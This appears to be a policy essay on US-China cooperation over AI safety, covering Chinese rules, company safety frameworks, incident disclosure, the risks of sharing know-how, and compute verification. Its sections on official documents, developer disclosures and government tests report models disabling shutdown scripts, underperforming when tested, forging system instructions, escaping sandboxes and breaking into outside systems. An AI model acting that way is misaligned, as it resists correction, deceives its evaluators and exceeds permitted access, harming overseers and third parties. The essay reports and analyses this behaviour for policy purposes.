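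Dafoe was warning about badly aligned AI several years before the chip controls of October 2022, which counts against the claim. Many safety advocates, including MIRI and the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier", also want to be able to slow American companies. The American proposal for an incident channel left out chip controls.

The US administration also has little need for a pretext, since Bessent and Trump openly want to stay ahead of China. It defends its controls mainly as a matter of national security and leadership, and would probably keep them even if nobody worried about losing control of AI.

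Chinese suspicion is strongest toward proposals under which China would slow its AI development while remaining subject to chip controls. Americans could reduce this suspicion by offering safety measures they would take even if China were not a competitor, and by accepting the same obligations themselves. An agreement to report accidents easily meets these conditions, but a limit on training that preserves the US lead does not. Chinese negotiators have good reason to treat such a limit as a demand about power rather than safety.

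## Whether both countries treat the dangers as real

A government has little reason to rely on a rival's promise to guard against a danger the rival doesn't believe in. MIRI's treaty would be fragile if one signatory privately dismissed the risk of extinction from AI, because that government would expect to gain by cheating. Limited cooperation requires less trust, since each country tests its own models for its own benefit, but officials who see no danger won't fund the tests. Supporters of an American lead in AI expect Chinese developers to be careless, and critics in Beijing suspect that Americans talk about safety to hide a wish to stay ahead.

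In the assurance game above, restraint is the better choice only if the rival is more than two-thirds likely to hold back. Suppose that a government that fears AI holds back nine times in ten, and one that does not fear it always races. Restraint is then the better choice only if the chance that the rival fears AI is above 74 per cent.

Speeches can hardly raise an estimate that far. Suppose Washington sees a 50 per cent chance that Beijing is frightened of AI, and then a Chinese leader warns of losing control of it. If there is a 90 per cent chance that a frightened government would give that speech, and an 80 per cent chance that one that only wanted a good reputation would, Washington's estimate should rise only to 53 per cent. Suppose Beijing instead blocked a profitable Chinese model because it failed a safety test. If there is a 30 per cent chance that a frightened government would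 do this, and a 5 per cent chance that an unconcerned one would, the estimate should rise to 86 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show why rules are stronger evidence than speeches, and why actions that require a sacrifice are stronger evidence than rules.

### What officials and researchers say

Official Chinese documents have named loss of control over AI as a risk since 2024. The main one is the AI Safety Governance Framework, non-binding guidance that TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, drafts under the direction of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). In the first version, the committee wrote that it could not rule out that AI might one day obtain resources, copy itself and seek power, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The September 2025 revision added the possibility of a sudden,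 unexpected leap in AI's intelligence and made preventing loss of control a principle of governance.

The latest version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), came out on 14 September and describes some of these dangers as having already happened. The committee cites models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, deliberately performed worse when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment into outside systems to raise their scores. It also asks for monitoring of whether self-improving AI could exceed people's ability to predict and control it. But the committee gives innovation first priority, and it lists other countries' export controls among the risks to AI safety.

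Chinese official bodies differ in how worried they are. A major state-affiliated think tank accepted that human-level AI might escape control but ranked this a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term, according to AI Safety in China, the newsletter of the research group Concordia AI. Some of the alarm is about American power and what an adversary might do with AI that works as intended. In September 2026, for example, State Security Minister Chen Yixin warned that American models such as Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure.

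Judging by official statements alone, Beijing takes loss of control more seriously than Washington does. In the United States, the strongest warnings come from companies and their employees. President Trump and Treasury Secretary Bessent talk mainly about the danger of losing to China, although their administration proposed the incident channel. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) reported that China's Foreign Ministry cited warnings from the American AI industry when it called in September for safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control".

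Chinese experts disagree among themselves, as American ones do. On 30 September Zeng Yi, who co-led the UN-centred framework described above, argued in a newspaper for Communist Party cadres that nobody should develop or deploy superintelligence until scientists have confirmed that people can control it. He also warned of an AI "Chernobyl moment". Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* contrasts Zeng with Tang Jie of the developer Z.ai, who has named superintelligence and self-improving AI as his company's goals.

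Brian Tse, who now runs Concordia AI, says that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but frame and rank them differently (Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*). Tse knows both groups well, but his work also depends on their having something in common. A survey would be a better check. In the 2016 survey that 80,000 Hours took as its model, researchers who had been undergraduates in China gave a median of 28 years until machines could outperform people at every task, compared with 76 years for those who had been undergraduates in the United States. But these answers are a decade old and concern timing, and someone who expects powerful AI soon may still think it will be safe.

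### What the rules require

China has binding rules on AI, but most of them concern dangers other than catastrophic ones. Since August 2023, companies have had to register generative AI models and pass a security assessment before releasing them to the public, if the models could influence opinion or mobilise people. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), providers must show respect for socialist values, fair commercial dealing and reliability, among other things. A recommended technical standard from April 2025 adds detail on 31 kinds of risk, including discrimination and violations of individual rights. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these rules deal mainly with content and ordinary security, and that developers have no duty to test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

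Emergency planning comes closer to catastrophic risk. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 puts AI security incidents on the same monitoring list as earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025 TC260 followed with guidelines for companies that offer generative AI, dividing incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. The guidelines follow the four phases of Chinese emergency law:

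1. Before an incident, the company prepares its staff and procedures.
2. It monitors what goes into and comes out of its models, preferably automatically and in real time.
3. If something goes wrong, it acts quickly to contain the harm.
4. Afterwards, it reviews how well it responded.

This procedure would work for a runaway AI agent as well as for a leak of personal data. But AI Safety in China notes that the guidelines mention frontier risks only briefly, and that the AI clause added to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 created no new legal requirements.

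Rules for AI agents are more specific. In May 2026 the CAC and two other government bodies named "operational loss of control" as a security risk and told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. Officials have also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Tse says would be the first in the world. Earlier in the year, regulators quickly restricted the popular agent OpenClaw in state companies and government offices because of data security concerns. This shows that Beijing will put safety ahead of rapid adoption, at least when the danger is immediate and familiar.

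Enforcement depends on tests that China does not yet fully have. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, said China still needed to put in place regular professional testing of safety guardrails, contaminated training data and hidden backdoors in open-source components, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026).

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on frontier AI. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord instead. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks and to report the most urgent incidents within 24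 hours. New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027.

The two systems therefore have different gaps. Chinese regulators can stop a release but are not required to test a model for catastrophic risks beforehand. US federal officials have no general power to stop a release, but California requires developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, and a developer that ignored its own plan would break state law. TC260's framework is not legally binding on Chinese developers.

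#### Where countries are least prepared

Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh also led the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026), which assesses how well 24 countries are prepared for frontier AI risks. It does not cover military AI. As with their 2025 framework, everyone in the writing group works for a Chinese institution or the conference, and the outside contributors, who include staff of Huawei, Tencent and MiniMax, do not necessarily endorse the text.

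The ratings of each country on 22 indicators are based on public information up to the end of August 2026. The table shows how often reasonably stable arrangements were found in each area, and which arrangement was the rarest.

| Area | Ratings showing stable arrangements | Rarest arrangement, and countries that have it |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions | 51% | Resources and capacity to carry out policy (7 of 24) |
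| Monitoring and response | 44% | Registers of AI systems and audits of their activity (6) |
| International coordination | 41% | Cross-border notices and joint exercises (7) |
| Verification | 36% | Reporting of incidents and near misses (6) |
| Technical safety | 34% | Limits on what a deployed system may do (5) |
| Accountability | 27% | Control of data, supply chains and open-source models (5) |

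An incident channel needs both domestic reporting and cross-border notices, and both are among the rarest arrangements in the table. The percentages cover all 24 countries together and, according to the paper, should not be used to rank countries. They measure whether countries have made arrangements, which is easier to learn from public documents than whether those arrangements work.

The writers go further than most governments on superintelligence. They say nobody has rigorous scientific grounds for expecting people to keep control of it, and they advise caution in both research and deployment until that changes. But they consider fraud, false information and failures in critical systems more pressing, because those harms are already common. Chinese regulation has a similar order of priorities.

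### What companies have promised and published

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty AI companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Each company would set thresholds at which a model became too dangerous without further safeguards, and say what it would do if a model reached them. If safeguards could not bring the risk back below the threshold, the company would not develop or release the model.

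According to Zhang and colleagues, none of the three Chinese signatories, Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI, had published such a framework by December 2025. Twelve of the other seventeen signatories had published one, and five had broken the same promise, bringing the total without a framework to eight of twenty. The Chinese companies did much worse than the rest, but three companies are too few to show a national pattern.

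There is little sign that the Chinese record improved in 2026. The World Internet Conference report cites OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta as examples of companies whose frameworks include capability thresholds. Its Chinese examples are mostly white papers on securing models and computing systems, from companies such as Huawei and Baidu. MiniMax staff contributed to the report and could have pointed out a framework if their company had one. But the report gives selected examples rather than a check of every signatory, so Z.ai or MiniMax may have published something that it omits.

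In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance, also made a domestic pledge to test models before release and throughout their use. Five more joined in July 2025, when an industry group updated the pledge to include risks from misuse in "frontier fields". Yet Concordia AI found that only three of the thirteen Chinese developers it examined had published results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks but did not publish the results.

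Chinese developers already have a voluntary framework to follow, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory released in July 2025 and updated a year later. A developer first predicts what a planned model will be able to do, then tests it before release and keeps monitoring it afterwards. If the model approaches a "yellow line", the developer adds protection and oversight before continuing. If it crosses a "red line", for instance by making harmful biological agents easier to acquire and spread, the developer may halt further work or cancel the release. The thresholds cover cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control, much as American companies' frameworks do.

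Research is further along than company practice. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia AI counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier AI safety over the previous six months, and identified 11 research groups that had written many of them. Well before the accidents of 2026, then, China had people able to do this work. But the count doesn't show whether developers used the results, and researchers may choose a topic because journals and funders like it.

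American companies publish more about safety but have also weakened their commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing the difficulty of acting alone. This is weak evidence that Anthropic had stopped worrying, since a developer that fears the dangers may still race if it expects others to. Publishing a framework or a test result is far easier than pausing, so failing to publish is stronger evidence of indifference.

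### What developers disclose when something goes wrong

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic publicly disclosed several incidents in which their agents had entered other organisations' systems, although no general US federal rule required the disclosure. Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, asks whether a Chinese developer would disclose such incidents. Chinese rules from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public, so public disclosure can depend on officials who may prefer to keep an incident quiet.

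The government can also redirect what a company wants to disclose. Z.ai published a list of software vulnerabilities found by its model GLM-5.3, and said it included only vulnerabilities that were already public. The list later disappeared from Z.ai's website, where the company now says that future findings will go through state databases.

Even so, Chinese developers have candidly reported some problems with their models in technical papers. Moonshot AI wrote that its Kimi K3 sometimes crashed the company's systems in early testing, because more capable agents explore more aggressively. DeepSeek reported that a model had reached the code-sharing site GitHub even though other routes were blocked, tried to forge official system instructions, and brought down internal systems. Xiaomi and Z.ai described agents that used their network access to look for answers outside the test.

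None of the papers Colville read describes an agent breaking out of a properly secured environment or harming an outside organisation. Outsiders cannot tell from these papers whether Chinese developers have avoided such accidents or have had them and told only the authorities. They also could not count on a victim to disclose an accident publicly, as Hugging Face did in July, because a Chinese victim would face the same pressure to report privately as a Chinese developer.

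### Ratings and government tests

The most widely used comparison of companies comes from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Twice a year it asks outside experts to grade leading developers. For the summer 2026 edition, seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). They relied mostly on public documents and reporting, and also used companies' survey answers. An A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0. The scores below come from eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026).

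| Company | Country of owner | Result | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | United States | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | United States | Below the top three, above F | Yes |
| Z.ai | China | Below the top three, above F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | Below the top three, above F | No |
| DeepSeek | China | F | No |
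| xAI | United States | F | No |
| Mistral | France | F | No |

American companies had the three best results but also one of the three worst. The Chinese company Z.ai answered the survey, but the American company xAI did not. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably point out that the American average obscures one company's failing grade, and that no American company earned better than a C+. All nine companies did worst on existential safety, which covers their plans for keeping control of much more powerful systems. No company had scored above a D in that area in Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

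The method favours companies that publish a lot. A Chinese developer that gives its test results only to a regulator gets little credit for them, and one that does not answer the survey loses a chance to explain itself. The Future of Life Institute also says in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) that it wants the grades to embarrass companies into improving, so the standard is deliberately demanding. The index is good evidence of how much developers let outsiders see but weaker evidence of how safe their models are, and eWeek notes that the scores do not certify safety.

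Britain's AI Security Institute has tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, an American one. In August 2026 Kimi K3 bypassed the institute's sandbox, or closed test environment, according to The Straits Times. Colville, writing in October, says no outside evaluator has shown a Chinese model breaking through a properly configured sandbox. Both accounts can be true only if the institute's sandbox was not properly configured. Given instructions and network access, frontier models like Mythos Preview carried out multi-step attacks on their own, though on undefended practice networks. These results don't show which country's models are safer, because the first concerns what a model did without permission and the second concerns what models could do when told to.

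Chinese bodies also run tests. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, evaluated fifteen code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. It rated two of them high risk, partly because people without expertise could often use them to produce complete attack code. This shows that a state institute was willing to criticise leading Chinese products. The academy invites companies to register for its 2026 assessments (ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*). If registration is voluntary, a company that expects a bad result can choose not to register.

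### What would show that concern governs conduct

The clearest evidence that China treats the dangers as real would be a decision to stop a Chinese model because it might cause a catastrophe. The CAC already assesses many models before release, so it could add tests for biological weapons or escape from human control without creating a new agency. Zhang and colleagues recommend that regulators require such tests and make developers maintain frameworks like those promised in Seoul. If the mandatory standard for agents includes a test for loss of control and bars the sale of models that fail, Beijing will have accepted a real sacrifice. A standard that only asks companies to "improve" their safeguards would be much weaker evidence.

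In the United States, the accord's auditors could provide similar evidence if they found a serious fault, the company delayed a profitable release, and outsiders could confirm both. Anthropic took a step in this direction by postponing its next training run, but it chose the length of the delay itself. Federal officials have given less evidence. They could give more by asking Congress for the power to stop a dangerous release by an American company even when a Chinese rival is close behind.

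A new survey could help if it asked about conduct as well as belief. It could ask researchers in both countries, anonymously, whether a safety test had ever delayed a release at their company and whether a manager had ever overruled a warning. Chinese and American respondents would need to do similar jobs, since a professor in Beijing and an engineer in San Francisco might disagree for reasons unrelated to nationality. Employees who feared that officials could identify them would probably give whatever answer seemed least likely to get them in trouble, and that problem is likely to be worse in China.

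## Whether cooperation strengthens the rival

Even a government that is sure its rival fears AI may refuse to cooperate on safety, because cooperation could strengthen the rival. Some methods that make a model safer also make it more capable. Experts who discuss a danger may reveal what their country's best models can do. Joint work may expose other secrets, such as the weak points of a power grid. A partner with access to shared software or models could also sabotage or misuse them.

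The usual example of a safety method that adds capability is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to give answers that earn higher ratings. This makes the model less likely to produce harmful answers but also more useful for whatever its owner wants. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives other examples. A test of how well a model can hack could help someone train it to hack better. Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings partly to judge whether it is safe, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs, which are especially valuable to developers who are short of chips, as many Chinese developers are.

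Effective safety advice can also backfire by encouraging the rival to use AI more. RAND compares such advice to seatbelts and brakes, which let a driver go faster. If American advice halved the chance of an accident each time the Chinese military used AI, but the added confidence led the military to use AI three times as often, the expected number of accidents would rise by half. The advice would reduce accidents only if use less than doubled.

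A common reply is that Chinese researchers will discover most of these methods anyway. RAND partly accepts this but notes that even a few months' lead could matter. The harm from an exchange then depends on how much time it saves the rival. If the American lead is about seven months, a method that saves Chinese developers one month shortens it by a seventh. Explaining RLHF today would save them no time, because developers in both countries have used it for years. Much other safety research is also public, and in 2017 China overtook Britain as the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers.

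### Spreading know-how and disclosing capabilities

Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams wrote IAPS's 2024 paper to help organisers of unofficial dialogues choose safe topics. They treat spreading know-how and disclosing capabilities as separate dangers. An expert would spread know-how by explaining how to train a better hacking model. If the expert only let slip that an American company already has such a model, nobody would learn how to build it, but China could respond by strengthening its defences. A government that knows exactly what its rival can do may also act more boldly.

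Disclosure is hard to avoid because showing concern reveals information. If American experts keep raising the danger of AI-designed pathogens, their Chinese colleagues may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that American models have become better at biology. A company that suddenly strengthens its safety measures gives a similar hint.

It is unclear whether such leaks would also speed up a race. Guest and Williams cite two mathematical models. In one, more disclosure makes a race more dangerous, but in the other it does so only when a small lead greatly raises a developer's chance of finishing first.

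The table gives examples of how they rate topics.

| Subject | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Company practice | How to organise outside audits and red teams | Details of how a company audits a particular model |
| Regulation | Lessons from each country's rules | Which dangers regulators should deal with most urgently |
| Keeping AI from third parties | Norms on what research to publish | How companies protect their models' weights from theft |
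| Safety methods | Detecting unusual behaviour, or making models averse to gaining power | Better ways of training on human feedback |
| Tests | Whether a model could escape human oversight | Whether a model could help make a weapon |

Testers use clever prompts or extra training to bring out a model's full ability, so advice on testing for bioweapons knowledge is partly advice on how to get that knowledge from a model. A rival has much less use for a model that escapes everyone's control, including the rival's, so tests for loss of control get a different rating.

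This distinction has weakened since 2024. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they escaped human oversight by hacking, so testing whether agents can escape oversight also tests an offensive ability. Guest and Williams partly foresaw this problem, warning that METR's work on whether models can copy themselves might help anyone who wanted to build better agents. Tests that involve breaking out of a closed environment now belong with the higher-risk topics. Tests of whether a model deliberately performs worse when it detects that it is being tested are still fairly safe to share.

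### Why verification and protocols do better

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) assesses four areas of work for four risks. The areas are verification research, which develops ways to check claims about AI systems; protocols, which are written procedures and standards; infrastructure, which means shared computers and software; and evaluations, which test what models can do.

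| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

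Protocols are best suited to cooperation because their writers codify what both sides already know, without working on an AI system. Two governments can agree on what counts as an AI incident, for example, without revealing how any model works. The main danger is political, since governments and companies often push for standards that favour their own products.

Verification carries relatively little risk of strengthening a rival because it usually confirms a claim instead of uncovering something new. An inspector checking whether a company trained a model on a particular dataset needs only a yes or no, which reveals much less than a list of the data the company used. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries photographed one another's territory from the air with certified cameras of a fixed resolution. A partner could still build a hidden flaw into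 a jointly designed checking tool and later use it to fake compliance. Publishing the code and paying outsiders to find flaws would make this harder.

Sharing computers is riskier because a partner could use them to train harmful models. Working together on evaluations is also riskier because testers may need secret knowledge of weapons or cyberattacks. RAND is stricter and considers it safer to avoid technical subjects altogether. It prefers topics such as risk management and incident reporting, where Americans could learn from China's experience with mandatory reports.

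The ratings are judgements, and Bucknall and colleagues did not compare the benefits of each area, so a topic may be rated safe because cooperation on it would achieve little. No area is rated worse than moderate, so the results do not rule out cooperation on evaluations, including the exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects.

### A worked case: testing whether models help make pathogens

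Suppose government testers in both countries want to know whether new models could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. Each country's testers use their own secret questions to test their own country's models, but the two groups agree on how to run the test and report the result. Applying the four risks to each part of the test divides it as follows.

| Part of the test | Share it? | Reason |
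|---|---|---|
| Procedure, such as how long volunteers work with the model and whether a comparison group uses only a search engine | Yes | It describes sound experiments and contains no dangerous biology |
| Result category, such as "no added help", "helps trained biologists" or "helps amateurs" | Yes, once the model is public | Before release, it would reveal a company's progress |
| Questions and correct answers | No | They show which steps experts find hard, and would let someone training a weapons model measure progress |
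| Methods of bringing out the model's full ability | No | They can improve other models directly |
| Model weights | No | The recipient could copy the model, study it or remove its safeguards |
| Detailed outputs | No | A correct answer may amount to instructions |

Small tricks can have large effects, which helps justify the ban on sharing methods. For example, telling earlier models to "think step by step" greatly improved their performance on many tasks, and some developers later built the phrase into their systems.

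If the questions stay secret, neither office knows whether the other means the same thing by "helps amateurs". They could check by running their separate tests on the same five open-weight models. If they agree on how to categorize four but not the fifth, they can compare their procedures to find out why, using a harmless microbe as an example. Chinese companies would give up little, because most of their models are already public.

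Closed American models are harder to check because Chinese testers would have to trust the American result. Bucknall and colleagues mention early experiments with secure environments that keep test data private. A later version might run one country's test questions on the other country's model inside a sealed computer that releases only the result category. Both governments would need to be confident that nobody had tampered with the computer.

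Waiting for a model's release is also risky, because a thief could steal it first. The developer's government could then use the incident channel to warn the other side that a stolen model may help amateurs make pathogens. The warning would disclose a capability, but the thief would already have it.

### American help with weapon locks

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, electronic locks that keep anyone without the code from setting off a nuclear weapon. A Soviet weapon launched by accident or by a rogue officer could have killed Americans, so better Soviet control protected both countries. Bucknall and colleagues add that the early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away sensitive weapons information.

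China got no such help. Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, visited China's Lop Nur test site in 1982 and brought back a request for the technology. Hecker (2026) recounts in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that Department of Energy officials refused, saying the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow it, which Agnew thought very short-sighted. RAND instead attributes the failure to cooperate with China partly to a lack of earlier contact between experts. American officials feared that better locks would encourage Pakistan's military to keep weapons closer to launch.

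The Soviet case shows that a country can make its rival safer without making it much stronger. But a nuclear weapon's lock is separate from the explosive and does not make the bomb more powerful, whereas RLHF changes the AI model itself. In addition, most of the methods China might want are owned not by the US government but by American companies, which compete with Chinese ones.

Protecting model weights from theft is a closer parallel to the locks. Each country would be safer if terrorists could not steal the other's best models. Bucknall and colleagues suggest common security standards that let each company keep its own defences confidential. Supporters of deterrence by sabotage would object, because defences that keep out terrorists would also hinder American spies.

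### The laboratory exchange of the 1990s

Contacts between American and Chinese nuclear weapons scientists, which grew out of visits that began in the late 1970s, gave the United States valuable intelligence. Agnew took home rock samples from the Lop Nur test site for analysis. In 1990 China let in a party of five, knowing that only two were weapons scientists. The other three had links to American intelligence analysis. According to AFSA, the professional association of American diplomats, what such visitors learned about the depth and geology of the test tunnels later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese weapons more precisely. In return, the Americans taught the Chinese how to account for nuclear material and monitor arms control.

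*The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998) traces the formal programme to a State Department request in July 1994. The exchanges ran from 1995 to 1998. In 1999 a US House committee led by Christopher Cox alleged that China was using them to steal classified information about nuclear weapons. The programme did not continue after the accusation, according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014).

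China denied stealing any secrets, and some of the committee's own members criticised the report, as the Arms Control Association noted. The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky disputed the theft allegations in *The Cox Committee Report*, a collection of critiques (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999). Another contributor, Marco Di Capua of the Livermore weapons laboratory, insisted in *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* that elaborate controls had protected American secrets from the beginning.

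Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, argues that theft does not explain China's success. China tested its first atomic bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967, years before these contacts began. But those tests are weak evidence on whether theft helped China develop the newer warheads at issue in 1999, and Hecker and Di Capua were defending their own laboratories' work.

The episode shows that both sides can gain from an exchange, but that its organisers may be unable to prove to outsiders that nothing leaked. Organisers of AI talks could prepare for accusations of leaks by having security officials approve each presentation in advance and by recording what each side shares.

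The risk of leaks is in some ways greater with AI than with nuclear weapons. American nuclear scientists worked under long-established secrecy rules, while an AI researcher may not realise that a casual remark gives away something valuable. A country that steals a warhead design still needs nuclear material and factories, but a developer who hears of a better training method can try it the same day. The United States would also learn much less from visiting a data centre than from visiting a nuclear test tunnel, because less of the work inside is visible.

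Cooperation on keeping nuclear material safe lasted longer than the exchange between weapons laboratories. The two governments opened a training centre near Beijing in 2016, and although official work has since stalled, experts from both countries met there in July 2026, according to NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear dangers.

### Which exchanges survive the objection

Cooperation is least likely to strengthen a rival when it covers incident notices, shared definitions, testing procedures and lessons from regulation. These give a rival little or no help in building stronger models, and American and Chinese policy documents already share some of these concerns. Published research is also safe to discuss, as long as participants do not add unpublished details. Joint work on verification tools is reasonable if the partners publish the designs and leave out sensitive hardware, although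 laws in both countries restrict some joint research regardless of its risks.

The two governments can share the procedure and the result category for tests of dangerous abilities, but should keep the rest secret. The objection that cooperation strengthens the rival is valid for sharing model weights, unpublished training methods, details of security systems, or ways to elicit a model's offensive abilities.

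The worry that making AI safer will lead people to use it more is strongest for military systems. Advice that makes a Chinese drone more reliable could lead commanders to use it more often, while testing whether an AI model would help someone make a pathogen gives them no reason to do that. Promises to keep people in charge of particular decisions, such as the use of nuclear weapons, also avoid the problem, because they limit how a military uses AI without making its systems work better.

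Someone who wants the United States to keep its lead can accept all of these exchanges, because they reduce that lead little or not at all. But binding limits under a treaty like MIRI's would require inspectors to count chips and check what companies do with them, and those inspectors could learn how a rival builds and protects its data centres.

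## Whether compliance could be checked

Inspecting data centres is worthwhile only if inspectors could catch a government that cheats. Algorithms and data take up almost no space, so most researchers who study verification propose checking the hardware instead. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars and use as much electricity as a small town.

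### Why a large training run is hard to hide

A common rule of thumb is that a training run takes about six operations per parameter for each training token. Parameters are the numerical values that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in the training text. The computer uses roughly two of the six operations to make a prediction and the other four to work out how to correct it. A model with one trillion parameters that trains on 17 trillion tokens therefore needs about 10²⁶ operations.

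Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose they achieve 40 per cent of that rate. To do 10²⁶ operations, one chip would need 10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds, or 2.9 million days. To finish in 100 days, a developer needs about 29,000 chips. At $30,000 each, they cost about $870 million, and they draw about 29 megawatts (MW).

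A smaller cluster is easier to hide but takes longer to do the same computation. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how visible clusters of different sizes would be. The table combines its findings with the assumptions above.

| H100 chips | Power | Time for 10²⁶ operations | Time for 10²⁴ operations | What gives the site away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 29 days | 7 hours | Its size, power supply and cooling plant |
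| 10,000 | 10 MW | 10 months | 3 days | A cooling plant too large for the building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 8 years | 1 month | Little, since hospitals and hotels have similar cooling |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 79 years | 10 months | Nothing, since it fits in a 12-metre container |

(MIRI's draft treaty credits an H100 with about two and a half times this speed, perhaps because chips work faster on less precise numbers, so its times for hidden clusters are shorter.)

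How well anyone could check a limit depends on where governments set it. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared set a ceiling on training compute, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would take almost eight years to exceed the highest ceiling and three days to exceed the lowest.

### What an inspector has to establish

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) presented the first detailed design for checking compliance. Chips would record traces of their work, developers would keep records that explain those traces, and governments would track chips from the factory so that nobody could secretly stockpile them.

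Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper without peer review, broke the inspector's job into four questions:

1. Did the company really do the work it declared?
2. Did that work follow the rules?
3. Did the declared chips also do something else?
4. Does anyone have a large stock of chips that nobody declared?

Strong answers to three of the questions don't make up for a weak answer to the fourth, because a government that wants to cheat will exploit the weak one. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of checks: security features inside chips, devices that record network traffic, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. They treat satellite images and searches for hidden sites only as supplements, because a determined government could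 get round them.

The table groups these methods in the order in which inspectors would probably use them.

| Method | What it can detect | What the inspector learns | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaring chips and sites | Nothing alone, but it gives other checks a list to work from | Who owns how many chips, and where | Company records exist, an international register does not |
| Satellite images and power records | Large undeclared sites | Location and rough size | Exists |
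| Inspections | Missing, moved or altered chips | Layout, equipment and some security measures | Exists for nuclear sites, and on a small scale for chips |
| Features inside chips | What each chip computed | Possibly everything, unless encryption limits it | Basic versions exist, but ones that would resist a state are an idea |
| Devices on network links, and power sensors | Work that doesn't match the declaration | Samples of traffic or power use | Early research |
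| Re-running samples of declared work | False accounts of how a developer trained a model | Code, data and the model, unless a sealed computer does the work | Early research |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Anything the staff know | Whatever the staff disclose | Exists in other fields |

### Declared chips and hidden ones

Governments can track new chips because few companies make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI processors, only three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Governments could keep a register that records each chip's path from the factory to a declared data centre.

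Chips already sold are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, though knowing who owns a chip doesn't show where it is. Epoch attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming owners, and about 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these but would still leave around a million unaccounted for. A million H100s could do the 10²⁶ run in three days.

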